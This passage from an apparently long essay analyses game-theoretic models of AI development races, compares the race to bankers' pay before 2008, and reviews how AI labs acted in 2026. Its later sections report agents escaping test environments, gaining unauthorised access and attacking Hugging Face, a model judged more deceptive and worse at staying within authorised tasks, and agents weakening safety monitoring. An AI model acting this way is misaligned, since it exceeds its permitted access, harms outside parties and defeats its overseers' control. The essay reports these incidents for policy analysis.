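Here *N* is the number of players and *w* is the value of winning divided by the extra loss from a catastrophe, compared with surviving but losing the contest. Polborn concludes that two players are the worst case when *w* is small, because a slight edge is more likely to decide a contest against one rival than against nine. But the formula implies that three players are more reckless than two if *w* is above 1. A catastrophe costs owners who care only about profit no more than losing the race would, so their *w* is extremely high and every extra rival makes the race more reckless.

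Polborn compares AI developers with the physicists of the Manhattan Project, who worried that a nuclear explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would not go ahead if the chance of this was more than about three in a million. A calculation put it slightly lower, and the project continued. Polborn thinks nobody could have known the risk that precisely and suggests that 1% may have been a more realistic estimate.

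### Racing at a loss

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, while safety makes AGI less likely to be catastrophic but delays it. In equilibrium, if more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends more of them on speed and the risk of catastrophe rises.

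In the model, reaching AGI has a positive expected value for a firm when the market is below a critical size. Above that size, the expected value is negative, but the firms race anyway.

Suppose the labs in the example also count a catastrophe as a loss of 1,000. Taking the whole market is then worth 600 − 400 = 200 on average at a 40% risk, and 400 − 600 = −200 at a 60% risk. Even at the higher risk, a lab whose rival is already hurrying would hurry too, because it would get −400 on average by hurrying and −600 by being careful.

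In a UChicago Harris article (2026), Dziuda explains that firms race at a loss "because other firms are racing". This explanation assumes that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it races. A firm that could protect itself by leaving would not race at a loss.

Whether limiting firms' computing power makes AGI safer also depends on the critical market size. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because firms spend some of the extra resources on safety, so limiting their computing power could increase the danger. When there are many firms, limits make AGI safer.

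### Why the size of the loss can cancel out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which its author revised in May 2026, models the decision to deploy AGI. Two risk-neutral states compete, and the first to deploy is the leader. Let *V* be the value of a safe AGI, *q* the chance that it is safe, *D* each side's loss from a catastrophe, *I* the cost of deploying and *S* the follower's share of the prize. Then:

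leader's payoff = (1 − *S*)*qV* − (1 − *q*)*D* − *I*

follower's payoff = *SqV* − (1 − *q*)*D*

Each side wants to deploy first if the leader's payoff is higher. As noted earlier, the shared loss, here (1 − *q*)*D*, cancels out of this comparison, which leaves:

*V* > *I* / [(1 − 2*S*)*q*]

Suppose deployment costs 100, AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, a catastrophe costs each side 1,000 and the follower gets nothing. Each side will then rush to deploy if AGI is worth more than 125, even though the leader loses on average unless AGI is worth more than 375. If AGI is worth 200, for example, the leader's average payoff is −140 and the follower's is −200.

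The paper calls the range from 125 to 375 the "suicide region". If the loss from a catastrophe doubles to 2,000, the region grows to between 125 and 625, because the greater loss makes deployment a worse idea but does not make either side wait.

This result assumes that if one side waits, the other will deploy immediately and be just as likely to cause a catastrophe. In the two-lab example, this is the case in the rows where the rival hurries. If the rival is careful, the loss doesn't cancel out. At a 40% risk, a lab that counts a catastrophe as a loss of 1,000 gets 200 by hurrying and 500 by being careful, so the loss deters it from hurrying.

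The paper contrasts AGI with a nuclear standoff, where waiting preserves the peace and a greater potential loss does discourage a first strike. It also cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which states can agree to develop AGI safely if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first. Those states choose before the race begins, whereas in the preemption game the rival is already racing. Which model fits AI companies therefore depends on whether a company that waits can expect its rivals to wait too.

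The probability of a catastrophe affects the deployment threshold even in the preemption game, because an unsafe AGI earns the leader no prize. If the chance that AGI is safe falls from 80% to 50%, neither side deploys until AGI is worth 200, up from 125. This weakens the paper's prediction that a "warning shot", an AI disaster that people survive, would do little to slow the race. A warning shot would raise the threshold if it convinced both sides that AGI was less likely to be safe, but not if it only convinced them that a catastrophe would be worse.

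Greater danger can also lead a developer to deploy sooner if it thinks its AGI is safer than its rival's. If it gives its own AGI an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's a 70% chance, deploying first reduces the expected loss by 100. That equals the whole cost of deployment, so the developer would deploy however little AGI was worth to it. This motive grows with the size of the possible loss.

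### Firms that can see each other stop

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two firms, each of which advances its technology until it chooses to stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is advancing, a catastrophe may end both firms' profits. Once both stop, there is no further risk of catastrophe and they keep earning.

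Another month of progress raises all of a firm's future profits by some percentage but also puts all of them at risk. The firm therefore stops once the monthly hazard rate reaches that percentage. If a month's progress would raise profits by 2%, the firm continues at a hazard rate of 1% a month and stops at 3%.

When firms see each other's decisions immediately, the race goes no further than the point at which a firm would stop if its rival's technology were frozen at the same level. If one firm stops there, the other sees this and stops too because it has nothing to gain by going on, so neither needs to fear being left behind. The race goes at least as far as a firm would go if its rival had never made any progress.

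A race within these limits can still be very dangerous. With the parameters from one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations, the cumulative chance of a catastrophe is about 44% at the lower limit and 78% at the upper one. If the firms always split the market equally, whoever was ahead, they would stop when that chance reached about 22%.

Racing forever can be an equilibrium if each firm is slow to learn that the other has stopped, because the firm that stops first falls behind while its rival continues to endanger both. It can also be an equilibrium if each firm suspects that the other is irrational and will never stop.

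In another illustration, which treats the model's unit of time as a year, a firm takes two years on average to notice that its rival has stopped, and a race would cause a catastrophe after one year on average. If each firm gives the other less than about a 9% chance of being rational, both race forever in every equilibrium. If they give it a 50% chance, two rational firms race forever with a probability of at most about 4%. Moderate trust makes an endless race unlikely here because the danger is so high compared with the gain from advancing.

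Faster news doesn't always help. It means a firm loses less by waiting for its rival to stop first, so at intermediate levels of trust it can eliminate an equilibrium in which both firms would have stopped immediately. But once news is fast enough, stopping first becomes worthwhile.

### Keeping pace with safety research

In a second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let firms slow down and later speed up again. They assume that safety research advances at a fixed rate and that danger arises only when the leading firm's technology gets ahead of it. The firms can race at full speed or keep pace with safety research.

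Let *α* be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and *g* the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. In the simplest case, the hazard rate is a constant *λ* whenever technology is ahead of safety.

| Hazard rate | Equilibrium behaviour |
|---|---|
| *λ* below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Firms can race, but they can't keep pace with safety indefinitely |
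| *λ* between the two limits | Firms may race or keep pace |
| *λ* above (1 − *g*)*α* | Firms can keep pace, and always racing is no longer an equilibrium |

There are two limits because a firm loses more profit by slowing down alone than by slowing down together with its rival. A firm that slows alone gives up all the profit growth from its own extra progress. If both slow, each gives up that growth but also loses less profit to its rival's progress.

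Even when the risk is high, the leader races forever if safety research starts far behind, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth and leaving the firm in danger for too long.

Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain at intermediate risk. AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, so a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside the companies, such as staff from the nonprofit METR, could shorten the time this takes to detect by tracking unreleased models.

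### Why three labs take 18 months instead of 69

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much rivalry might speed up AI development. The model begins with an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose a fixed share of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable.

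A lab's payoff is the chance that everyone survives, multiplied by the discounted value of its business and its chance of winning a commercial prize. Going faster improves its chance of winning but leaves less time for safety research. The labs race harder than they would under a common rule, both because they want to win the prize and because each counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds for the industry.

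| | Computing power spent on capability research | Months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing labs | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Racing labs, each counting all the danger it adds | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Racing labs, with no reward for speed in the contest | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if this reduces the cumulative hazard by at least:

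*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*s*

There are *N* = 3 labs, the monthly discount rate *r* is 0.25%, and the prize makes up a share *s* = 50% of everything the labs stand to gain. The contest's sensitivity, *κ*, is 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5. The reduction required for another month of delay is then about 8.3%, 7.5 points of which come from the contest. Under a common rule, the labs would accept the same delay for a reduction of only 0.25%.

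The contest's share of the danger depends on which of two causes we remove first, the contest itself or labs' failure to count all the danger they add. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If labs already count all the danger they add, the contest accounts for only 39% of the gap. The average is 65%. The figures differ so much because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger will take three times as much risk for the same chance of winning.

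The results rely heavily on assumptions. The 75% chance of catastrophe and the 18-month period come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the sensitivity of the contest so that the racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research. The model therefore calculates how sensitive the contest would have to be for three labs to race this fast, rather than predicting that they would.

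If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the contest accounts for 44% of the gap on average. If that chance is below about 12%, delay prevents so little danger that labs would spend more than half their computing power on capability research even without the contest. The labs' payoffs also leave out what they earn from customers in the meantime, which could change how long a delay they would accept. A common rule limited to 12 months of delay would still leave a 47% chance of catastrophe.

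### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, it commits each company to internal controls that monitor its models, a team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that oversees the results. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI.

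Gan predicts that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab gains as much from speed as before. The accord could still lead the labs to devote more of their computing power to safety. If every lab raised that share from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. But the labs would also raise the share they devote to capability research from 50% to 75%. Under a common rule with the same share for safety, the chance of catastrophe would be 4%.

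The prediction about speed follows almost directly from the model's assumptions, since the accord changes nothing that the labs weigh when they choose their speed. Gan also doesn't model how well the audits would work. Fudenberg and Koh's work on hidden models suggests that audits could slow the race by showing each lab that its rivals aren't secretly getting ahead. But the accord doesn't require the labs to publish the results, so rivals may not learn enough from the audits to trust each other.

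### Whether greater danger stops a race

The models' results differ partly because "greater danger" can mean a more likely catastrophe or a worse one. Firms that care only about profit treat all catastrophes that would end them alike, so only the probability of one can influence them. The prospect of a worse catastrophe can deter a firm that counts the harm, but only if the firm's restraint makes the catastrophe less likely.

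| Model | Effect of greater danger |
|---|---|
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Firms may race even when reaching AGI has a negative expected value |
| *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | A worse catastrophe has no effect, but a more likely one delays deployment |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | A higher hazard rate shortens the race if the danger ends when firms stop |
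| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | A high enough hazard rate makes it possible to keep pace with safety |
| Gan | Labs slow down if extra time makes AI safer |

A firm's restraint can reduce the danger if its rivals slow down in response or if safety research advances in the meantime. In Gan's model, if safety knowledge never improved, delay would only expose everyone to danger for longer, and labs wouldn't slow down even under a common rule.

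Fudenberg and Koh consider a danger that continues after both firms stop. A firm then stops when its proportional gain from advancing is no greater than the rise in the hazard rate divided by the sum of the discount rate and the hazard rate. This threshold is lower when the hazard rate is already high, because the firm has less expected future profit to lose. Suppose the discount rate is 10%, and a year's progress would raise profits by 5% and the hazard rate by one percentage point. If the hazard rate is already 5% a year, the threshold is 1/15, or about 6.7%, and the firm stops. If it is already 20%, the threshold is 1/30, or about 3.3%, and the firm continues.

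These predictions are for rational firms, but in the race experiment described earlier, people didn't become more careful when the maximum risk rose from 60% to 90%. There is therefore little reason to expect danger to stop a race unless developers can also see what their rivals are doing and use the time they gain to make AI safer.

### Sharing the prize and binding every lab

Labs would have less reason to hurry if the winner had to share its prize. One proposal, a windfall clause, would commit developers in advance to sharing extraordinary profits from AI. In the two-lab example with a 40% risk, if the winner had to give its rival just over 17% of the market, a lab with a careful rival would also be careful. But a lab whose rival was hurrying would keep hurrying unless the loser received at least half.

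*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a formula for the share the follower needs so that neither side deploys before doing so is in their joint interest. With the numbers used earlier, that share is 40%. Equal sharing would remove the incentive to deploy first, but each side would then prefer that the other pay for deployment, which could delay even a safe system.

The paper also proposes that developers pay a deposit before deployment and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. To close the whole gap, the deposit would have to be twice each side's loss from a catastrophe. In the example, that is 2,000 for a system that costs 100 to deploy. The paper concedes that nobody could pay such a deposit for a global catastrophe, but a smaller one would still make a developer wait longer.

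A common rule instead limits what every lab may do. In the two-lab example, a rule requiring both to be careful would raise their average worth from 300 to 500, so both would have a selfish reason to support it. UChicago Harris makes the same point about AI companies that ask for regulation while investing billions in development.

The models differ on how much a single lab can achieve by slowing down alone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a firm credibly commits to slowing down, its rivals should slow down too. In Gan's calibration, if one lab cuts its capability research to the level of the common rule, the others cut theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. This lowers the chance of catastrophe to 57%, achieving 27% of the improvement that the common rule would bring.

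A lab that secretly broke a common rule could take the lead, and competition authorities might object to rivals agreeing on how fast to innovate. Gan's rule maximises the labs' joint payoff, which leaves out their customers and any harm to people outside the industry, so a rule in the public interest might set a different pace.

Gan finds that open source could have the same effect as a common rule if every lab published its findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead of the others, and each would bear all the danger its research added. In practice, labs publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals could use the research that labs do publish.

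### What convex payoffs would add

In all of these models, risk-neutral owners of ordinary shares race even if they hold no options and their companies have no large debts. They race because they could win a market from a rival and would lose it if they waited. Removing every option-like claim from an AI company's finances would therefore leave the basic incentive to race in place.

Convex payoffs could still make a race harder to stop. In the two-lab example, a debt-free lab with a careful rival gains by hurrying only if the risk of catastrophe is below 50%. Suppose the lab owes 300. Its shareholders then get 500 − 300 = 200 if it is careful, and 1,000 − 300 = 700 if it hurries and survives, so hurrying pays them more on average at any risk below 71%. At risks between 50% and 71%, the debt makes shareholders willing to break a truce that they would otherwise keep.

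| Debt | Debt as a share of the careful lab's value | Risk below which hurrying pays shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 115 | 23% | 56% |
| 190 | 38% | 62% |
| 300 | 60% | 71% |

The second and third rows use the two earlier estimates of Anthropic's leverage, which treat its computing commitments as debt. On those estimates, the commitments would raise the limit by 6 to 12 percentage points. This would change the lab's decision if the risk lay between the old and new limits. At a 40% risk, the lab would hurry with or without the debt.

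The effect also depends on careful labs sharing the market. If two careful labs instead each had an even chance of winning all of it, the debt would make no difference. Shareholders would receive 700 or nothing whether their lab hurried or not, so they would choose the strategy with the better chance of winning and surviving. Option-like payoffs therefore add most to the danger when companies could share the market but one of them is tempted to take it all.

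## How much of AI developers' conduct the payoffs explain

Race models don't show why any particular company hurries. Its leaders may be responding to the payoffs, or they may think that the danger is small or that someone more reckless would otherwise win. To judge how much the payoffs matter, we need to find cases where these motives would lead to different conduct.

### Other reasons to hurry

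Leaders may believe they can manage the danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the right choices can make AI's risks "very small", and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. A leader who acts on this belief should slow down after learning of a new danger even if the financial stakes stay the same, while one who acts only on the payoffs should slow down only if the danger also threatens profits.

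Leaders may also fear that a less careful rival would take the lead. According to Fortune, an AI insider named Marks said that companies keep building because of both commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Both motives give a company reason to hurry when a reckless rival is close behind, but only the profit motive gives it reason to stay ahead of a careful one.

Some people want to win for the sake of a mission or for status. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) retells a *New Yorker* account of OpenAI in 2017. Page Hedley, the company's policy and ethics adviser, presented executives with ways to avert a catastrophic arms race, perhaps through a coalition of labs. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept returning to the question "How do we win?" and to how they could raise more money.

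OpenAI was still a nonprofit and did not offer equity until 2019, so Brockman had no shares to protect, though he may have hoped for some later. The account is one person's memory of an old dispute, but it suggests looking for people who keep racing even when they have no financial stake, as we would expect of those who want to win for its own sake.

Investors may also pick people who were already bold. To separate this from the effect of incentives, we would have to follow founders before and after they received their shares, and compare them with founders whom the same funds turned down. The shares should change how founders behave if incentives matter, but not if selection is the only cause. Departures can also select for boldness, because when a worried researcher resigns, the remaining staff are bolder on average even if none of them has changed their mind.

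### Bankers before 2008

After the financial crisis, economists asked whether bankers had taken too much risk because their pay rewarded it or because they had not seen the crash coming.

In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010) compared 95 American banks. They calculated the value of each chief executive's shares and options at the end of 2006, then measured how the bank's shares performed from July 2007 to December 2008. The median stake was worth $35.6 million, and most of the executives held several times their yearly pay in their own bank.

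Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no sign that banks did worse when their chief executives stood to gain more from volatility. Options would have produced that pattern if they had driven these executives to gamble. The options also gave the executives only a small incentive to seek volatility. For the median executive, a 1% rise in the share price was worth about $500,000, and a 1% rise in its volatility about $53,000.

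Banks did worse, however, when their chief executives stood to gain or lose more money from changes in the share price. A one-standard-deviation increase in this incentive was associated with a return 9.6 percentage points lower. Yet the executives did not sell their shares before or during the crash, and they lost enormous sums. Fahlenbrach and Stulz think the executives probably took risks they expected shareholders to welcome and were surprised by the losses.

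*Bank CEO incentives and the credit crisis* (2009), a summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, called it implausible to blame the crisis on a conflict between chief executives and shareholders. But shareholders' interests can still conflict with everyone else's. Common shareholders' money funded only about 7% of the average bank's assets, so a bank's shares worked much more like options than Anthropic's do. An executive who served shareholders faithfully could have gambled at the expense of lenders and taxpayers without holding any options.

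*The Wages of Failure* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, 2010) challenged the idea that bankers had been ruined by the risks they took. Between 2000 and the banks' failure, it calculated, the top five executives at Bear Stearns received a total of about $1.4 billion from bonuses and share sales, and the top five at Lehman Brothers about $1 billion. Both sums far exceeded the value of the executives' shares at the start of that period. According to The Baseline Scenario (2009), a blog about the financial crisis, about four-fifths of the money came from selling shares.

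The two studies are compatible because they cover different periods. Fahlenbrach and Stulz looked at what executives still held when the crash came, while Bebchuk and colleagues also counted what executives had already taken out. But a net gain doesn't prove that executives made more by gambling than they would have by being cautious. For example, an executive who starts with shares worth 50, takes out 10 a year for eight years and ends with worthless shares has gained 30. The same executive would have gained 40 at a careful bank that paid 5 a year and preserved the shares' value.

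Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, observed bankers' beliefs separately from the effects of their pay. They used public records to trace the homes bought and sold by people who had attended a 2006 conference on securitisation, the business of turning mortgages into bonds. Most of these people were mid-level managers. Their jobs might have rewarded them for selling bad mortgages to others, but gave them no reason to overpay for their own houses.

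Managers who foresaw the crash might have sold their homes in time. Even if they couldn't predict its date, they could have avoided buying second homes or moving somewhere more expensive between 2004 and 2006. Cheng and colleagues compared the managers with two groups who had no inside knowledge of housing: stock analysts who didn't cover housebuilders, and lawyers who didn't specialise in property. The analysts worked at similar firms, so comparing the managers with them helped control for the effect of large bonuses on house purchases.

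The securitisation managers bought more second homes and moved to more expensive houses more often than the comparison groups, especially in Southern California, where the bubble was larger than around New York. Their homes also performed worse as investments. Managers whose firms did badly in the crash tended to do particularly badly with their own houses.

The records can't show whether some managers protected themselves in other ways, such as by betting against housebuilders' shares. The managers also weren't subprime borrowers, so their purchases reveal little about what they thought of the riskiest mortgages. Sincere optimism doesn't rule out bad incentives, either. Lenders who gain little from checking borrowers will check even less if they expect house prices to keep rising.

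### Applying the banking tests to AI

The managers in the housing study seem not to have seen the danger, but AI developers' leaders have publicly warned of catastrophe. If a mistaken belief explains their conduct, it is more likely to be overconfidence that they can manage the danger than ignorance of it.

It is hard to find an equivalent of the house purchases among AI developers. Executives who secretly expected their company to fail might sell its shares, but they might also sell to diversify. Personal investments can't test whether someone expects extinction, because no investment would protect them from it. A researcher who expected extinction might still buy a house and enjoy it in the meantime.

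The closest substitute is what people give up to act on their fears. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, which could have cost him $2 million in equity. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, and Alexander notes that he probably gave up millions of dollars. Coxon wrote on social media that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Fortune (2026)).

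These cases show that equity doesn't always prevent people from acting on their fears, but not how often it does, because we don't hear from people who had the same fears and stayed for the money. Marks also said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If money suppressed fear, we would expect the opposite, since senior staff usually own more shares. But this is one insider's impression, and people who joined a safety-minded company early may have been more worried from the start.

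### Start-ups and diversified companies

If convex payoffs make developers careless, independent start-ups should be less careful than AI units inside large companies with other businesses to lose. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) allows a rough comparison. In July, seven experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators, with an A worth 4 points.

| Developer | Ownership | Overall score | Grade on existential safety |
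|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Independent | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | Independent | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Part of a larger company | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | Part of a larger company | 1.32 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Part of a larger company | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | Part of a larger company | 0.65 | F |
| Mistral | Independent | 0.33 | F |

The three independent companies average 1.76 and the other four average 1.21, the reverse of the prediction. But Anthropic and Mistral, both start-ups, came first and last of all nine companies, so something other than ownership must explain most of the variation. Anthropic's founders were worried about AI before they started the company, and that may matter more than who financed it.

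The scores are also a poor measure of how safe each company is. They depend partly on how much a developer publishes, and the five companies that answered the institute's survey ranked in the top five. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the scores leave out much of what happened over the summer.

The order was different when Guidelight AI Standards graded five labs on their published plans for containing an AI that escapes their control. According to the design company ZURB, OpenAI came first with 3 out of 5, mainly because it had paused some work and described what it did, while Anthropic and Meta came last. A lab may stay silent partly out of legal caution, since breaking a very specific promise could expose it to a claim of deceptive marketing.

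According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that this happened before governments had replaced voluntary promises with anything lasting. Two of the four developers were start-ups and two were part of large companies with other major businesses, so competition explains the retreat better than venture finance does.

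### OpenAI after its restructuring

OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 apparently removed the caps on investors' returns, so it looks like a natural test of whether payoffs drive conduct. If they do, OpenAI should have become less careful afterwards.

Some evidence is consistent with the payoffs explaining developers' conduct. In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team, created to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). OpenAI's grade in the safety index fell from C+ in winter 2025 to C the following summer, while Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's stayed the same.

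However, OpenAI had already completed the restructuring when it received the earlier grade, so the fall in its grade isn't a before-and-after comparison. The institute also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, which may have affected some companies' grades more than others'. Investors had been pressing for the caps to be removed since at least 2024 and could have changed their behaviour in anticipation. Sam Altman had no equity before or after the restructuring, so it didn't directly change his payoff.

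OpenAI's conduct did not keep moving in one direction either. By August it was delaying a major model because of the danger.

### How the labs responded to danger in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In the most serious case, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Fortune reported that both developers paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and safeguards.

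*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said the attack had started a wider change in how the labs thought about developing more powerful models safely. The labs changed course soon after learning something new, while their ownership stayed the same, which supports the view that beliefs guide conduct. But the attack also threatened their reputations shortly before they hoped to go public, so concern for profit could have had the same effect.

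OpenAI then slowed the release of Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. The delay tested how Anthropic would respond when its closest rival became more careful. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic did not think it needed to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own report. In early September, Anthropic released updated models that addressed complaints about cost, data sharing and too many refusals. At about the same time, OpenAI said it would soon release Astra widely but would at first limit the model's strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)).

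A company that hurried only because it feared a reckless OpenAI should have had less reason to hurry that August, so Anthropic's decision is some evidence of a commercial motive. This evidence is far from decisive, since Anthropic may have judged its own models less dangerous, and Google and the Chinese developers had not stopped. But Anthropic had some reason to doubt its safeguards, because the UK's AI Security Institute had recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by the two companies' models during cyber tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

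OpenAI gave up more in September, when it shelved the planned October release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It was reportedly more deceptive than earlier models and worse at staying within authorised tasks.

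OpenAI was losing money and trying to raise more. If companies in that position tend to gamble, it should have released the model anyway. But a deceptive model could have driven away customers and investors, so a company protecting its future profits would also have held it back. The delay was also fairly short, since OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Astra by late November. The episode is good evidence that OpenAI will give up some revenue to avoid releasing a visibly faulty product. It is weaker evidence about whether OpenAI would give up a lead to reduce a danger that customers couldn't see.

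By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune. OpenAI soon described two more cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. Publishing such cases helps other developers learn from them, but it isn't clear evidence of voluntary restraint, since several states now have laws on incident reporting. The later cases also show that OpenAI kept using agents it could not fully control.

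Holding back a release can also look more cautious than it is. In August, Anthropic said it had no plans to release a stronger model, called Model 2, but its staff were using it "heavily" for coding, agentic work and producing data (Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026)). Anthropic earned nothing from customers for this model but could still use it to speed up its research.

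### Anthropic's delay after going public

Anthropic took stronger steps on 30 November, less than two weeks after its shares began trading. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks so that it had time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Anthropic also won't use a model that advances the frontier in research on making future models more capable for the first 14 days after training it.

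*AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) lists further measures, including a pause in the general release of new frontier models until Anthropic gets better at detecting misuse. The company was also moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards. Amodei calls these steps experiments and has not made them permanent.

Amodei considers a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, doubts that it gives the world much more time. In a model by the AI Futures Project, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The 14-day wait would do more if Anthropic kept it up, delaying the full automation of AI research by about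 two weeks.

Both views could be right, since a delay can hurt a company a lot without slowing the technology much. Anthropic may also use the six weeks to make the model safer, a benefit that an estimate of lost time doesn't include.

Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, to $98.85, after dipping below the offer price the week before. Other news may have moved the price, and one morning of trading proves little. But if investors welcomed the delay, the delay would be weaker evidence that Anthropic was putting safety before profit.

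According to the theory of franchise value, a company should become more careful as it has more to lose. Anthropic's record doesn't closely fit this pattern. Its valuation by investors rose about 16-fold between March 2025 and May 2026, yet by early June the company had weakened its promise to pause. It became more cautious in the autumn, when it was worth even more, but by then AI was also advancing faster, the Hugging Face attack had alarmed its chief executive, and raising a record sum had made a delay easier to afford.

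### Offers to slow down together

Several leaders have said they would slow down if others did. In June, Anthropic expressed conditional support for a pause within days of a similar statement from OpenAI. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that he would support one too. The Future of Life Institute points out that these offers depend on companies in several countries stopping at once on terms that everyone can verify. None of the leaders has defined what would trigger a pause or who would decide when to end it.

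We can't infer a lab's motives from these statements. In the earlier two-lab example with a 40% risk of catastrophe, a lab that cared only about money would support a rule that slowed both labs but refuse to slow down alone. A lab that feared a reckless rival would do the same. Hassabis's position also shows that conditional support for a pause isn't limited to companies financed by venture capital.

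Amodei made the conditions for slowing down more explicit in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued for a slowdown because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might do catastrophic damage. He offered immediately to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, but said that limits on the pace of progress would have to come through coordination among companies in democratic countries, and later with authoritarian governments. He wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

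Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, as did Hassabis and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed. These responses fit a simple financial motive, because Nvidia sells chips to competing developers and could lose sales if they all slowed down, whereas a developer that slowed along with its rivals might keep its place in the market. But Huang may also sincerely think the danger is exaggerated.

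Anthropic's October filing to investors was consistent with the essay. In Mowshowitz's reading, the company would accept the evaluators but would not slow the frontier on its own. The steps it announced a month later went further, but fell well short of what Amodei wants the law to require. He proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before any frontier developer can use a new model to improve the next one. Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days, about a sixth to a quarter as long. The difference gives a rough idea of how much more caution the company would accept if its rivals had to do the same.

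Companies have some reason to think that one company's restraint achieves little. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused the US Defense Department's demand for unrestricted use of its models and lost the contract. The department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks (Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026)). Anthropic accepted a real loss for its principles, which is hard to explain in purely financial terms. But the episode also supports the claim that another company will often step in when one refuses.

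Amodei argues that Anthropic can make its rivals safer by competing with them, because if good researchers choose Anthropic for its safety practices, other companies will copy those practices to recruit. He thinks this works best when Anthropic is ahead, which gives a company devoted to safety a reason to race. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's lead also encourages rivals to go faster. Amodei concedes that a company can set an example from second place, though less powerfully, so the mission doesn't strictly require Anthropic to lead.

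### Whether money shapes belief

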